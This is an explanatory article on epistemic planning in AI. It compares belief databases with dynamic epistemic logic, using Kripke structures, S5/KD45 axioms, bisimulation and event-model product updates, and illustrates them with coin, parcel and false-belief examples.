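# Dynamic epistemic logic and event models in multi-agent planning, compared with belief databases

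## What changes when a planner must reason about other agents' beliefs?

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, computes sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Epistemic planning extends it to problems where the goal or the conditions for taking an action concern what agents know or believe, as well as the state of the world. A robot assisting an elderly person must take account of what that person believes, and a security team must do the same for an intruder. *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) lists both among the field's long-term applications. Such problems are difficult because agents also hold beliefs about one another's beliefs, and an action can change these without changing the physical world.

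Ordinary planning does not represent agents' beliefs. Researchers have extended it to do so in two main ways. Planners based on dynamic epistemic logic store the beliefs as a graph of possible situations and compute a new graph after each action. Other planners use a belief database, a finite list of belief statements, and each action adds some statements and deletes others.

### Planning with a list of facts

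Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, uses a father who has ordered a birthday present for his daughter. The present is at the post office, and he wants it at home and wrapped by tomorrow. A state of this little world is a list of the facts that hold in it, and any fact missing from the list is false. The initial state is

At(Father, Home), At(Present, PostOffice).

Each action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can take the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

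| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go from x to y | The father is at x | He is at y and no longer at x |
| Pick up the present at x | He and the present are both at x, and he does not have it yet | He has it, and it is no longer lying at x |
| Wrap the present | He has it and it is not wrapped | It is wrapped |

To apply an action, the planner checks the precondition against the list, deletes the facts that become false and adds the ones that become true. Going to the post office replaces At(Father, Home) with At(Father, PostOffice). Picking up the present then replaces At(Present, PostOffice) with Has(Father, Present). The goal is a condition on the final list: the father is at home, he has the present, and it is wrapped. A plan is any sequence of actions that achieves the goal, such as going to the post office, picking up the present, going home and wrapping it.

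Classical planning assumes a world that is finite, fully observable, deterministic and static, meaning that nothing changes unless the planner acts (Bolander and Andersen, 2011, *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*). These restrictions allow fast planning. A task with *n* parcels to fetch has at least 2ⁿ possible states, but a planner need not visit them all, because it can work out from the action descriptions which steps look promising. By 2015, single-agent planners could produce plans of hundreds of actions within seconds (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015, *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*).

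### Where the list stops working

Now suppose there are two post offices and the father does not know which one has the parcel. No single list fits his situation, because leaving both locations off would mean that the parcel is at neither. Planners standardly handle this with a *belief state*, a set of lists, one for each way the world might be. The father knows whatever is true on every list in the set, so he knows that he is at home and that the parcel is at one of the two offices, but not which one.

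Bolander shows that the repair has a gap even with one agent. Suppose the plan begins with a trip to the first post office and an attempt to collect the parcel. The set again holds two lists, one in which the agent has the parcel and one in which it is waiting at the second office. He cannot tell while planning which will come about, but he will know once he has made the attempt. A bare set of lists does not distinguish this uncertainty from his initial ignorance, which waiting would not have resolved.

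A second agent complicates the problem further. The present is meant to be a surprise, so the goal now also requires that the daughter not know her father has it. In the classical version, he could wrap the present at the post office or at home, and either plan took four actions. If the daughter is at home, and people see what happens in the room they are in, only wrapping it at the post office keeps the secret. Yet both plans end with the same facts (father at home, present in hand, present wrapped). A planner that stores only these facts cannot distinguish the plan that works from the one that fails.

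Actions can also have beliefs as preconditions. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) uses a test problem called Grapevine, in which agents move between rooms and share secrets. An agent can broadcast a secret only if it currently believes that secret. In Bolander's example, the father can telephone the clerk at the first post office before he sets out, and the call is worth making because he knows that she knows whether the parcel is there.

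The planner must also represent false beliefs. In a well-known psychology test, which Bolander and Andersen adapt, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and another girl moves it to a box. Children under four tend to conclude that Sally knows the marble is in the box. A planner with a single list of facts can only give the same answer, because the list records where the marble is but not where Sally thinks it is.

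Belief databases roughly add facts such as "the daughter believes that her father has the present" to the list. But belief facts do not vary independently, unlike the father's location and the state of the wrapping paper. If the daughter comes to believe that the present is in the house, it must also become true that she considers this possible and no longer believes that the present is elsewhere. Somebody has to build these effects into every action. It is also unclear where to stop adding facts, because for every belief the list could also include who believes that she holds it.

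### Writing beliefs down

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, □i φ means "agent i believes φ", where φ can be any statement, including one about beliefs. Its dual, ◇i φ, means "agent i considers φ possible" and is short for ¬□i ¬φ (i does not believe that φ is false). If h stands for "the coin shows heads", then □Anne h means that Anne believes it shows heads. The formula ¬□Anne h is easy to confuse with □Anne ¬h. The first is true if Anne has no opinion about the coin, written ◇Anne h ∧ ◇Anne ¬h, while the second requires her to believe that it does not show heads.

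The father's reason for telephoning takes a little more care. Let p be "the parcel is at the first post office". He believes that the clerk knows the answer, one way or the other:

□Father (□Clerk p ∨ □Clerk ¬p).

The father believes that the clerk has a belief about whether p is true, written □Father(□Clerk p ∨ □Clerk ¬p). This is weaker than □Father □Clerk p ∨ □Father □Clerk ¬p, which would mean that he already has a view about which answer she would give, so he would not need to call her. The two formulas differ only in whether the "or" is inside or outside his belief, but much planning with other people depends on the weaker kind of belief.

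The *depth* of a formula is the number of nested belief operators, whether □ or ◇. The plain fact h has depth 0, □Anne h has depth 1 and □Bob □Anne h has depth 2. Ordinary gossip can reach depth 3. In an example from Muise and colleagues, Larry has heard that his daughter Nancy has been promoted (call this n) and looks forward to telling Moe, who has already heard. Larry's mistaken belief that Moe is unaware, □Larry ¬□Moe n, has depth 2. Moe believes that Larry knows about the promotion but does not realise that Moe knows too. The second part of Moe's belief, □Moe ¬□Larry □Moe n, has depth 3.

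So far □ has stood for both belief and knowledge. Logicians distinguish the two by the principles they require the operator to satisfy. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) sets out these principles as follows.

| Principle | Formula | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution (K) | □i (φ → ψ) → (□i φ → □i ψ) | yes | yes |
| Truth (T) | □i φ → φ | yes | no |
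| Consistency (D) | □i φ → ◇i φ | yes, since it follows from T | yes |
| Positive introspection (4) | □i φ → □i □i φ | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬□i φ → □i ¬□i φ | yes | yes |

The two resulting logics are usually called S5, for knowledge, and KD45, for belief. Both describe idealised agents who draw every logical consequence of what they know or believe and are never wrong about their own minds. In S5, whatever an agent knows must be true, while in KD45 an agent's beliefs can be false as long as they are consistent.

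Actions that some agents miss can turn knowledge into false belief. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues give an example with three agents, A, B and C, and a coin in a locked box to which only A has the key. A wants to learn which way the coin lies, and wants B, but not C, to know that she has learned it. She plans to distract C, signal B to look, open the box and peek. At the start, all three know that nobody knows how the coin lies. By the end A knows, but C, who noticed nothing, still thinks that nobody does. C's attitude can't count as knowledge, because principle T rules out false knowledge. Any planner that allows secret actions therefore has to work with belief, at least for the agents who miss them. A false belief can also be part of the goal. In the 2017 report edited by Baral and colleagues, the working group on knowledge and belief gives a planning problem in which agent 1 must make a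 fact f true while agent 2 goes on believing it false. The goal is □1 f ∧ □1 □2 ¬f, and agent 1 reaches it by making the change while agent 2 is not looking.

There is one more notion that no formula of fixed depth captures. Suppose every student arrives for class knowing that the instructor will be late. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each of them might still think that she is the only one who knows. If one student then says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. This is *common knowledge*. Writing E φ for "everyone in the group knows φ", it is the infinite conjunction

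C φ = E φ ∧ E E φ ∧ E E E φ ∧ …

The same definition with belief in place of knowledge gives common belief.

### A coin in a box

A smaller coin story with two agents is enough to compare the two approaches. A coin lies heads up in a closed box. The atom h means "heads is up". Neither Anne nor Bob knows whether h is true, and this is common knowledge between them. Four things then happen.

1. Anne peeks into the box. Bob watches her do it but cannot see the coin himself.
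2. Anne truthfully announces that the coin shows heads, and Bob hears her.
3. Anne secretly turns the coin over. Bob notices nothing and suspects nothing.
4. Bob opens the box in front of Anne and sees tails.

A classical state records only one change here, the removal of h at step 3. Steps 1, 2 and 4 leave the state unchanged, although an agent might choose any of them for its effect on somebody's beliefs. The steps also differ in who notices what. Bob sees that Anne looks but not what she sees, hears her whole announcement, misses the turning of the coin, and at the end finds the opposite of what she told him.

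### Two ways to store beliefs

Logicians had been describing this kind of information change for some time before anyone used their descriptions for planning. In 2011, Bolander and Andersen asked which sequence of actions leads to a state where the goal holds, given a description of what each agent currently knows and a set of actions described in dynamic epistemic logic. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel independently defined such plans at about the same time.

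The question spanned three research communities that had little contact with one another. Logicians studied the meaning of communicative acts, researchers in knowledge representation had theories of action and change, and planning researchers knew how to search for plans quickly. A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany brought them together in June 2017, following an earlier one in January 2014. The field now has its own contest, the International Epistemic Planning Competition, which is a track of the 2026 planning competition at the ICAPS conference in Dublin. Burigana and Fabiano wrote the official guide to its input language.

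Muise and colleagues divide the solutions into two classes. In the first, the planner keeps a Kripke structure, which is a set of possible worlds with arrows showing which worlds each agent considers possible. The planner updates this structure with an event model, a similar structure whose elements are events that may be taking place. In the second, the planner keeps a database of formulas and changes it by belief update and revision, which are rules for adding new information and removing whatever conflicts with it. Burigana (2025) makes the same distinction in *Epistemic Planning* and calls the second class "sentential approaches".

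A remark of Bolander's about classical planning helps explain why there are two classes. In classical planning, the list of true facts is both a set of sentences and a complete picture of the world, because whatever is not on the list is false. Once a planner must represent beliefs, its designers have to choose between storing sentences and storing a complete picture. A Kripke structure with a marked actual world is still a complete picture, because every belief formula, however deeply nested, is either true or false in it. A finite set of belief formulas generally leaves some questions open, but it looks much more like the lists that fast classical planners already handle.

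Muise and colleagues chose the database for that reason, and restricted its entries so that a classical planner could do the search. An entry can nest beliefs only to a fixed depth and cannot contain an "or". Such a database therefore cannot directly store the father's belief that the clerk knows whether the parcel is at her post office.

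## How does a Kripke structure record who believes what?

A Kripke structure contains only possible worlds and each agent's arrows between them, not belief formulas. A planner can work out from the arrows whether an agent holds a given belief, however deeply nested. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka first analysed knowledge in terms of possible worlds in 1962, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019).

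### Worlds, arrows and facts

Formally, a Kripke structure is a triple M = (W, R, V).

- W is a non-empty set of possible worlds, usually finite in planning.
- R gives each agent i an *accessibility relation* Ri, a set of ordered pairs of worlds. A pair (w, v) in Ri is an arrow labelled i from w to v. It means that if w were the actual world, i would consider v possible.
- V, the *valuation*, gives each world the set of atoms that are true there. All other atoms are false there, as in a classical state.

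An epistemic state is a pair (M, w), where w is the actual world. Truth depends on the world, and four clauses define it.

| Formula | True at world w when |
|---|---|
| p (an atom) | p is in V(w) |
| ¬φ | φ is not true at w |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at w |
| □i φ | φ is true at every world to which i has an arrow from w |

The last clause also determines the truth value of ◇i φ, which is true at w when φ is true at one or more of the worlds that i's arrows reach from w.

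The coin story starts with two worlds. The coin shows heads in w1, the actual world, and tails in w2, so V(w1) = {h} and V(w2) is empty. Anne has not looked, so in either world she considers both possible. She and Bob therefore each have the same four arrows: one from each world to itself and one in each direction between them.

- **h.** The atom is in V(w1), so the formula is true.
- **□Anne h.** Anne's arrows from w1 lead to w1 and w2, and h is false at w2. The formula is false. □Anne ¬h is false as well, because of w1, so Anne has no opinion.
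- **□Bob (¬□Anne h ∧ ¬□Anne ¬h).** Bob believes that Anne has no opinion. His arrows lead to w1 and w2, so the part in brackets must be true at both. From either one, Anne's arrows lead to a heads world and a tails world, so it is. The whole formula is true.

Leaving out two arrows is enough to represent the father's belief about the clerk. Let p again mean that the parcel is at the first post office, and take one world where p is true and one where it is false. The father has all four arrows, but the clerk has only an arrow from each world to itself. She therefore believes p in the first world and ¬p in the second. So □Father (□Clerk p ∨ □Clerk ¬p) is true, while □Father □Clerk p and □Father □Clerk ¬p are both false.

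### Common knowledge

To evaluate □Bob □Anne φ, one follows Bob's arrows and then Anne's. Common knowledge, C φ, is true at w when φ is true at every world reachable from w by a path of any length, using any agents' arrows. One can therefore check C φ by searching a finite graph instead of evaluating the infinite conjunction in the definition. In the coin story, only w1 and w2 are reachable, and at both worlds neither agent knows how the coin lies. So their ignorance is common knowledge, as the story requires.

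The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a three-world example in which everyone knows something that is not common knowledge. In a coin version of it, the coin shows heads in u1 and u2 and tails in u3. Every world has an arrow to itself for both agents. Bob also has arrows both ways between u1 and u2, and Anne has them between u2 and u3. If u1 is the actual world, both agents know that the coin shows heads. But Bob considers u2 possible, and in u2 Anne would not know this. Bob's arrow from u1 to u2, followed by Anne's from u2 to u3, leads to tails, so C h is false. The structure needs both u1 and u2, even though they contain the same facts. If u1 were removed and u2 were the actual world, Anne would no longer know that the coin shows heads.

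Definitions differ on whether a path may have zero steps. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2021) allows zero steps, so C φ is true only if φ is. This makes no difference for knowledge, since whatever people know is true, but it means that a group can't have a false common belief. The definition used here requires at least one step, so it allows false common beliefs.

### From arrows to S5 and KD45

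Each principle of knowledge or belief corresponds to a property of the arrows.

| Principle | Formula | Property of i's arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K | □i (φ → ψ) → (□i φ → □i ψ) | None needed |
| T | □i φ → φ | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | □i φ → ◇i φ | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | □i φ → □i □i φ | Transitive: if arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, one leads from w to u |
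| 5 | ¬□i φ → □i ¬□i φ | Euclidean: if arrows lead from w to v and from w to u, one leads from v to u |

For example, T cannot fail at w if w has an arrow to itself for agent i, because anything true at all the worlds that i can reach from w is then also true at w. If w has no such arrow, T fails when p is false at w and true everywhere else, because i then believes p at w although p is false there.

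S5 requires each agent's arrows to be reflexive and Euclidean, which makes them an equivalence relation. The arrows therefore divide the worlds into groups. Each world has arrows to every world in its group, including itself, and to no others. The father's arrows form one group of two worlds, and the clerk's form two groups of one.

KD45 replaces reflexivity with seriality and adds transitivity. From any world, agent i's arrows still lead to a group of worlds, each with arrows to every world in the group and to no others. But the starting world may be outside that group, in which case i has ruled out the true state of affairs.

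Seriality guarantees that at least one i-arrow leaves every world. If no i-arrow leaves a world, □i φ is true there for every φ, including contradictions, because no reachable world makes φ false. Some actions leave an agent in this condition even when it started with KD45 beliefs.

Burigana's tutorial has a small example in which both agents are mistaken. It is raining, and w1 is the actual world.

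| World | Weather | Anne's only arrow leads to | Bob's only arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | rainy | w2 | w3 |
| w2 | sunny | w2 | w3 |
| w3 | rainy | w3 | w3 |

Anne wrongly believes that it is sunny and correctly believes that Bob thinks it is rainy. Bob is right about the weather but wrong about Anne, because she believes that it is rainy in w3, the only world he considers possible. So he has no arrow to w1, even though it is raining there too. The arrows satisfy the KD45 conditions, and T fails at w1 for both agents.

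### The observer's view and the planner's view

So far each structure has had one marked world, which suits an outside observer who knows everything. An agent planning for itself often can't tell which world is actual, so Bolander lets an epistemic state have several *designated* worlds. A formula is true in the state when it is true at all of them. Designating every world that an agent considers possible gives that agent's own view.

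Suppose the parcel is at the second post office. The observer designates only the world where this is so, and "the parcel is at the second office" is therefore true in the observer's state. The father designates both worlds, so neither this sentence nor its negation is true in his state.

The choice affects which plans work. Suppose Anne wants Bob to believe that the coin shows heads. From the observer's view, she can achieve this by peeking and then truthfully announcing heads. Before peeking, Anne must also designate w2, where that announcement would be false, so she cannot rely on this plan. If an agent has false beliefs, its own view may leave out the actual world. In the weather example, Anne's view designates only w2, and a plan that works there may fail in the rain.

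Designated worlds also supply what bare sets of lists lacked in the father's trip to the first office. As he plans, there are two designated worlds both before and after his attempt to collect the parcel. His arrows connect the two worlds before the attempt but not after it, because by then he will know whether he has the parcel. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) point out that the belief states of ordinary planning are essentially S5 structures with a single agent. Every world in such a belief state has an arrow to every other, so arrows cannot be left out to show that he will know.

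### When two structures are equivalent

Different structures can represent the same beliefs. The coin example could include a second heads world, so that its worlds are x1 (heads), x2 (tails) and x3 (heads), with arrows for both agents from every world to every world. If x1 is actual, no formula distinguishes this state from the original one.

A *bisimulation* makes this precise. It is a relation that links worlds of one structure to worlds of another, and it must link the two actual worlds to each other. Whenever it links w to w′, three conditions must hold.

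1. The same atoms are true at w and w′.
2. For every i-arrow from w to a world v, there is an i-arrow from w′ to some world linked to v.
3. For every i-arrow from w′ to a world v′, there is an i-arrow from w to some world linked to v′.

In the example, we can link w1 to both x1 and x3, and w2 to x2. h has the same truth value in linked worlds. From any world in either structure, each agent can reach both a heads world and a tails world, so every arrow in one structure has a counterpart in the other.

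Bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same formulas. Condition 1 covers formulas without belief operators. Each nested belief operator adds one step along the arrows, and conditions 2 and 3 guarantee a matching arrow for each step. Conversely, in finite structures, two states that satisfy the same formulas are bisimilar. A planner can therefore replace a structure with the smallest bisimilar one, which saves memory during search.

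Two worlds can share the same facts and still differ in what agents know. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Ann and Bob each hold a red card, and Ann has told Bob the colour of hers. Bob puts his card face down and leaves the room. When he comes back, he does not know whether Ann has looked at it. Representing his uncertainty requires two worlds in which both cards are red, one where Ann knows the colour of Bob's card and one where she does not.

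*Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) uses *possibilities* instead of worlds and arrows. A possibility assigns a truth value to each atom and a set of possibilities to each agent. Bisimilar Kripke structures all correspond to the same possibility, so this representation avoids duplicates.

### What the representation assumes and costs

If ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is true at every world where φ is true. An agent who believes φ therefore also believes ψ, a property logicians call *logical omniscience*. On this account, someone who believes the rules and clues of a sudoku already believes the completed grid. The property follows from the truth clause for □i, so no choice of arrows removes it. A planner that works with people may therefore predict that they will draw conclusions that they will not reach in time, or at all.

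Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's replies to the problem of logical omniscience fail. Jago finds that Max Cresswell's reply can be repaired, but that it then reduces to a model that treats knowledge in terms of sentences. Defenders of possible worlds have often criticised this idea, which is roughly the one behind a belief database.

The atoms are also fixed from the start, so every agent is aware of every atom, even if it is uncertain whether the atom is true.

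The main practical drawback of a Kripke structure is its size. If nobody knows anything about *n* independent facts, every combination of them is possible, and the structure needs 2ⁿ worlds. No smaller structure is bisimilar to it, since any two of these worlds differ in some fact. Ten coins in closed boxes require 1,024 worlds and more than a million arrows per agent. Twenty coins require more than a million worlds.

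*Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) studies two ways to avoid listing the worlds. Binary decision diagrams encode a set of worlds as a compact graph, and "mental programs" are short programs that turn a world into others that the agent considers possible. Both can save a lot of memory, but they make formulas harder to evaluate relative to the size of the input. Evaluating formulas about public announcements takes polynomial time on an explicit Kripke structure but is PSPACE-complete on the compact representations, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

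### Getting a structure from a description

People who set up planning problems would rather write a few formulas than draw thousands of worlds, but a formula is usually true in many structures. For example, "the coin shows heads" leaves open whether Bob knows this, whether Anne knows whether he does, and so on. With two agents, the sentence is true in infinitely many structures, no two of which are bisimilar.

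In *Finitary S5-Theories*, Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2014) identified a class of descriptions without this problem. These descriptions use four types of formula, in which φ contains no belief operators.

| Type | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ | φ is true in the actual world |
| 2 | C □i φ | It is common knowledge that i knows φ |
| 3 | C (□i φ ∨ □i ¬φ) | It is common knowledge that i knows whether φ |
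| 4 | C (¬□i φ ∧ ¬□i ¬φ) | It is common knowledge that i does not know whether φ |

A *complete clause* is an "or" statement that contains every atom once, either plain or negated, such as p ∨ ¬q when the atoms are p and q. For every agent and every complete clause, the description must also contain or imply a formula of type 2, 3 or 4. Son and colleagues call such a description a *finitary S5 theory*. They prove that, up to equivalence, only finitely many structures satisfy it and all of them are finite. If the theory contains only formulas of the four types, these structures differ only in which world is actual.

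The algorithm builds the structure directly. In the description of the father and the clerk, it is common knowledge that the clerk knows whether p and that the father does not.

1. Create a world for each combination of facts that the type 2 formulas allow. There are none here, so this gives a p world and a ¬p world.
2. Give every agent arrows from every world to every world.
3. For each type 3 formula, delete i's arrows between worlds that disagree about φ. This removes the clerk's two arrows between the worlds.
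4. Any world where the type 1 formulas hold can be the actual one. There are none of these either, so both worlds qualify.

A thorough description takes at least 2ⁿ formulas per agent, or 2,048 for two agents and ten atoms. Son and colleagues therefore suggest a convention like the one for facts missing from a classical state. If the description implies neither that an agent knows a complete clause nor that the agent knows whether it is true, then it is assumed to be common knowledge that the agent does not know whether it is true. The formula h alone is then enough to produce the start of the coin story.

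The thoroughness condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose two children can each see whether the other has a muddy forehead, but not whether they do themselves, and all this is common knowledge. If the second child is muddy, the first knows that at least one of them is, but if the second is clean, the first cannot tell. So no formula of type 2, 3 or 4 is true for the clause "at least one child is muddy", yet only one structure fits the story up to bisimulation, and it has four worlds.

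Burigana and colleagues' planner requires a finitary S5 theory when the user describes the initial state in formulas, so that description cannot include a false belief. Later states only have to satisfy KD45, which allows false beliefs. For Sally to be wrong about her marble from the start, the user has to supply the Kripke structure explicitly. Otherwise, an action has to make her wrong, such as someone moving the marble while she is out of the room.

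## How does an event model update those beliefs when an action occurs?

When Anne peeks into the box, Bob can see that she is looking, but not whether she sees heads or tails. His uncertainty about the action has the same form as his uncertainty about the coin, in that he does not know which of several possibilities is real. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, therefore represented actions by Kripke structures too, with possible events in place of possible worlds. An operation called *product update* combines the structure for the current state with the structure for the action to give the next state.

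### What an event model contains

An event model is a quadruple A = (E, Q, pre, post).

- E is a finite, non-empty set of events that may be taking place.
- Q gives each agent i a set of arrows Qi between events. An arrow from e to f means that if e is taking place, i considers it possible that f is.
- pre gives each event a *precondition*, a formula that must be true at a world for the event to occur there.
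- post gives each event a *postcondition* for every atom. The postcondition is a formula, and the atom is true after the event exactly when that formula was true before it. Most atoms keep their values, so in practice one lists only those that may change.

An *epistemic action* is a pair (A, e0), where e0 is the event that actually occurs.

Each event resembles a classical action, but its precondition is also an observation, as van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2008) point out in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*. An agent who recognises the event learns that its precondition was true. For example, anyone who sees the father wrap the present learns that he has it. Likewise, if the event "Anne sees heads" has the precondition h, Anne learns h when she recognises the event.

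An event that turns the coin over has ¬h as its postcondition for h, so heads becomes tails and tails becomes heads. Bolander and Andersen use a simpler format in which an event can only make atoms true or false, as in a classical list of effects. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that this format loses no generality, because one can split an event by outcome. Turning the coin over becomes one event with precondition h that makes h false and another with precondition ¬h that makes h true. The descriptions get longer, though, since an event that changes *n* atoms may split into 2ⁿ events.

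### Combining a state with an action

An action (A, e0) is *applicable* in an epistemic state (M, w0) if the precondition of e0 is true at w0. Product update then builds the new state in four steps.

1. **Worlds.** The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) where w is a world of M, e is an event of A, and e's precondition is true at w.
2. **Arrows.** Agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i has an arrow from w to v in M and an arrow from e to f in A.
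3. **Facts.** An atom p is true at (w, e) exactly when e's postcondition for p is true at w.
4. **Actual world.** The new actual world is (w0, e0).

To see why the rule for arrows is right, suppose that e has just occurred in w. Bob can exclude the possibility that f has occurred in v if he remembers having already ruled out v, or if what he noticed rules out f. Otherwise he has no reason to exclude (v, f), so there must be an arrow to it from (w, e).

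This reasoning assumes that agents do not forget distinctions they could once draw (perfect recall), that they gain information only by observing events (no miracles), and that whether they can tell two events apart does not depend on the world in which the events occur (uniformity). The names are the logician Johan van Benthem's, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People often violate perfect recall.

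Baltag and colleagues also treat an agent's uncertainty about the world as independent of its uncertainty about the event, except that an event cannot occur where its precondition is false. This lets a modeller write an action once and use it in any state. In a card example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob leaves his red card face down and Ann may have looked at it. The event model includes an event in which Ann sees a white card, although Bob knows his card is red. That event can occur only in worlds where Bob's card is white, and Bob has no arrow from the actual world to any of these, so after the update he still does not consider it possible that Ann saw a white card. The same event model would work straight after the deal, before Ann has told Bob her own colour.

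### Step 1: Anne peeks

At the start of the coin story, the coin shows heads in the actual world w1 and tails in w2, and both agents have arrows from each world to both worlds. The peek has two possible events, and Bob is the only agent who can't tell them apart.

| Event | Precondition | Change of fact | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1: Anne sees heads (actual) | h | none | e1 | e1, e2 |
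| e2: Anne sees tails | ¬h | none | e2 | e1, e2 |

Two worlds and two events make four pairs.

| Pair | Is the precondition true? | New world |
|---|---|---|
| (w1, e1) | Yes, h is true at w1 | w3, heads (actual) |
| (w1, e2) | No, ¬h is false at w1 | none |
| (w2, e1) | No, h is false at w2 | none |
| (w2, e2) | Yes, ¬h is true at w2 | w4, tails |

Anne had an arrow from w1 to w2, but she has none from e1 to e2, so she has no arrow from w3 to w4. She has none from w4 to w3 either, so her only arrows go from each world to itself. Bob has arrows from w1 to w2 and from e1 to e2, so he gets an arrow from w3 to w4. By the same reasoning, he gets arrows from w4 to w3 and from each world to itself.

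At w3, then, □Anne h is true. Bob considers both w3 and w4 possible. Anne believes h at w3 and ¬h at w4, so □Bob (□Anne h ∨ □Anne ¬h) is true, but □Bob h is false. Bob now has good reason to ask Anne, just as the father has good reason to ask the clerk at the post office.

Before Anne peeks, the designated worlds from her own view are w1 and w2. The designated events are e1 and e2, since she does not know which will occur. In such cases, Bolander and Andersen count an action as applicable if every designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event, which is true here. The new designated worlds, w3 and w4, each pair a designated world with a designated event. Anne has no arrow between them, so she can foresee that she will know how the coin lies, but not which way it will be.

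### Step 2: Anne announces heads

A public announcement needs only one event, because everybody recognises what is happening.

| Event | Precondition | Change of fact | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3: Anne announces heads (actual) | h | none | e3 | e3 |

| Pair | Is the precondition true? | New world |
|---|---|---|
| (w3, e3) | Yes, h is true at w3 | w5, heads (actual) |
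| (w4, e3) | No, h is false at w4 | none |

Only w5 is left, with an arrow to itself for each agent. Every path from w5 leads back to w5, so C h is true, meaning it is common knowledge that the coin shows heads. In general, a public announcement deletes the worlds where the announced formula is false and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The modeller still has to decide which formula a speaker announces. People normally assert only what they believe, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends □Anne h over h as the precondition. Here the choice makes no difference, since both formulas are true at w3 and false at w4. The choice matters when Ann, who has just picked up a red card and has not seen Bob's, tells him "we do not both have white cards". If the precondition is only that this statement is true, the announcement deletes one of the four possible deals. If the precondition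 is that Ann knows it, the announcement deletes two deals and Bob learns her colour, because she could know it only if her own card is red.

Announcing a formula also doesn't guarantee that anyone will believe it afterwards, so a planner cannot assume that telling Bob φ will make him believe φ. Suppose that Anne, after peeking, had said "the coin shows heads and you don't know it", which is h ∧ ¬□Bob h. This is true at w3 and false at w4, so the update again leaves one heads world. In that world Bob knows that the coin shows heads, so Anne's sentence has become false.

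### Step 3: Anne secretly turns the coin

Bob suspects nothing, so the third event model needs an event in which nothing happens. The symbol ⊤ stands for a formula that is always true, so both events can occur in any world.

| Event | Precondition | Change of fact | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4: Anne turns the coin (actual) | ⊤ | h takes the value of ¬h | e4 | e5 |
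| e5: nothing happens | ⊤ | none | e5 | e5 |

Bob's only arrow from e4 leads to e5, so if e4 is taking place, he is convinced that Anne is not turning the coin.

| Pair | Is the precondition true? | New world | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w5, e4) | Yes, always | w6, tails (actual) | w6 | w7 |
| (w5, e5) | Yes, always | w7, heads | w7 | w7 |

In the actual world w6, the coin shows tails and Anne knows it. Bob considers only w7 possible, where the coin shows heads, so □Bob h is true although h is false. Anne's only arrow from w7 leads back to w7, so □Bob □Anne h is also true, meaning that Bob wrongly believes Anne believes heads. He also believes that heads is common knowledge. Anne correctly believes that Bob believes heads (□Anne □Bob h), because her arrow from w6 leads back to w6 and his arrow from there leads to w7.

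The world w7 is a copy of w5. Pairing the old worlds with the event "nothing happens" reproduces the whole old structure, and the update needs this copy because Bob's beliefs should not change. Secret actions therefore tend to enlarge the structure, which becomes a problem when a planner must search long sequences of them.

### Types of action

The three steps illustrate three common types of action, which Burigana also uses to introduce event models. Logicians call an action *ontic* if it changes facts and *epistemic* if it changes only what agents know or believe.

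| Type | Step | Events | Agents who do not see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private sensing | 1 | One for each thing the observer might see | Confuse these events with one another |
| Public announcement | 2 | One | None |
| Private change of fact (private ontic action) | 3 | The change, and "nothing happens" | Consider only "nothing happens" possible |

An event model specifies separately whether an action changes facts and who notices it, so the two can be combined in different ways. Bolander's *Epistemic and doxastic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* models a hidden coin toss as two events the agent cannot tell apart, one that makes heads true and one that makes it false. If neither Anne nor Bob can distinguish the events, applying this action to a single world produces the same two-world structure that the coin story begins with.

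Sensing also comes in several forms. Suppose Anne looks at the coin at the start of the story and sees heads. Bob's beliefs afterwards depend on how much he noticed.

| What Bob notices | Events | Bob's arrows | Worlds afterwards | What Bob then believes about Anne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She looks | Sees heads, sees tails | From each event to both | 2 | She knows how the coin lies |
| She may have looked | Sees heads, sees tails, nothing happens | From each event to all three | 4 | She may or may not know |
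| Nothing | Sees heads, nothing happens | From each event to "nothing happens" | 3 | She does not know |

Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi (2026) work through the middle case in *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, using the example of a letter that Anne may have read. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi work through the last case, in which Bob is wrong about Anne but not about the coin.

Small changes to the arrows can also decide whether an agent ends up mistaken or merely unsure. In Bolander and Andersen's version of the marble story, it is common knowledge that Ann has the chance to move the marble while Sally is out of the room. Sally therefore has arrows both ways between "Ann moves it" and "Ann leaves it", and when she comes back she does not know where the marble is. To believe it is still in her basket, as in the original test, she would need her only arrow from "Ann moves it" to lead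 to "Ann leaves it", as Bob's does in step 3.

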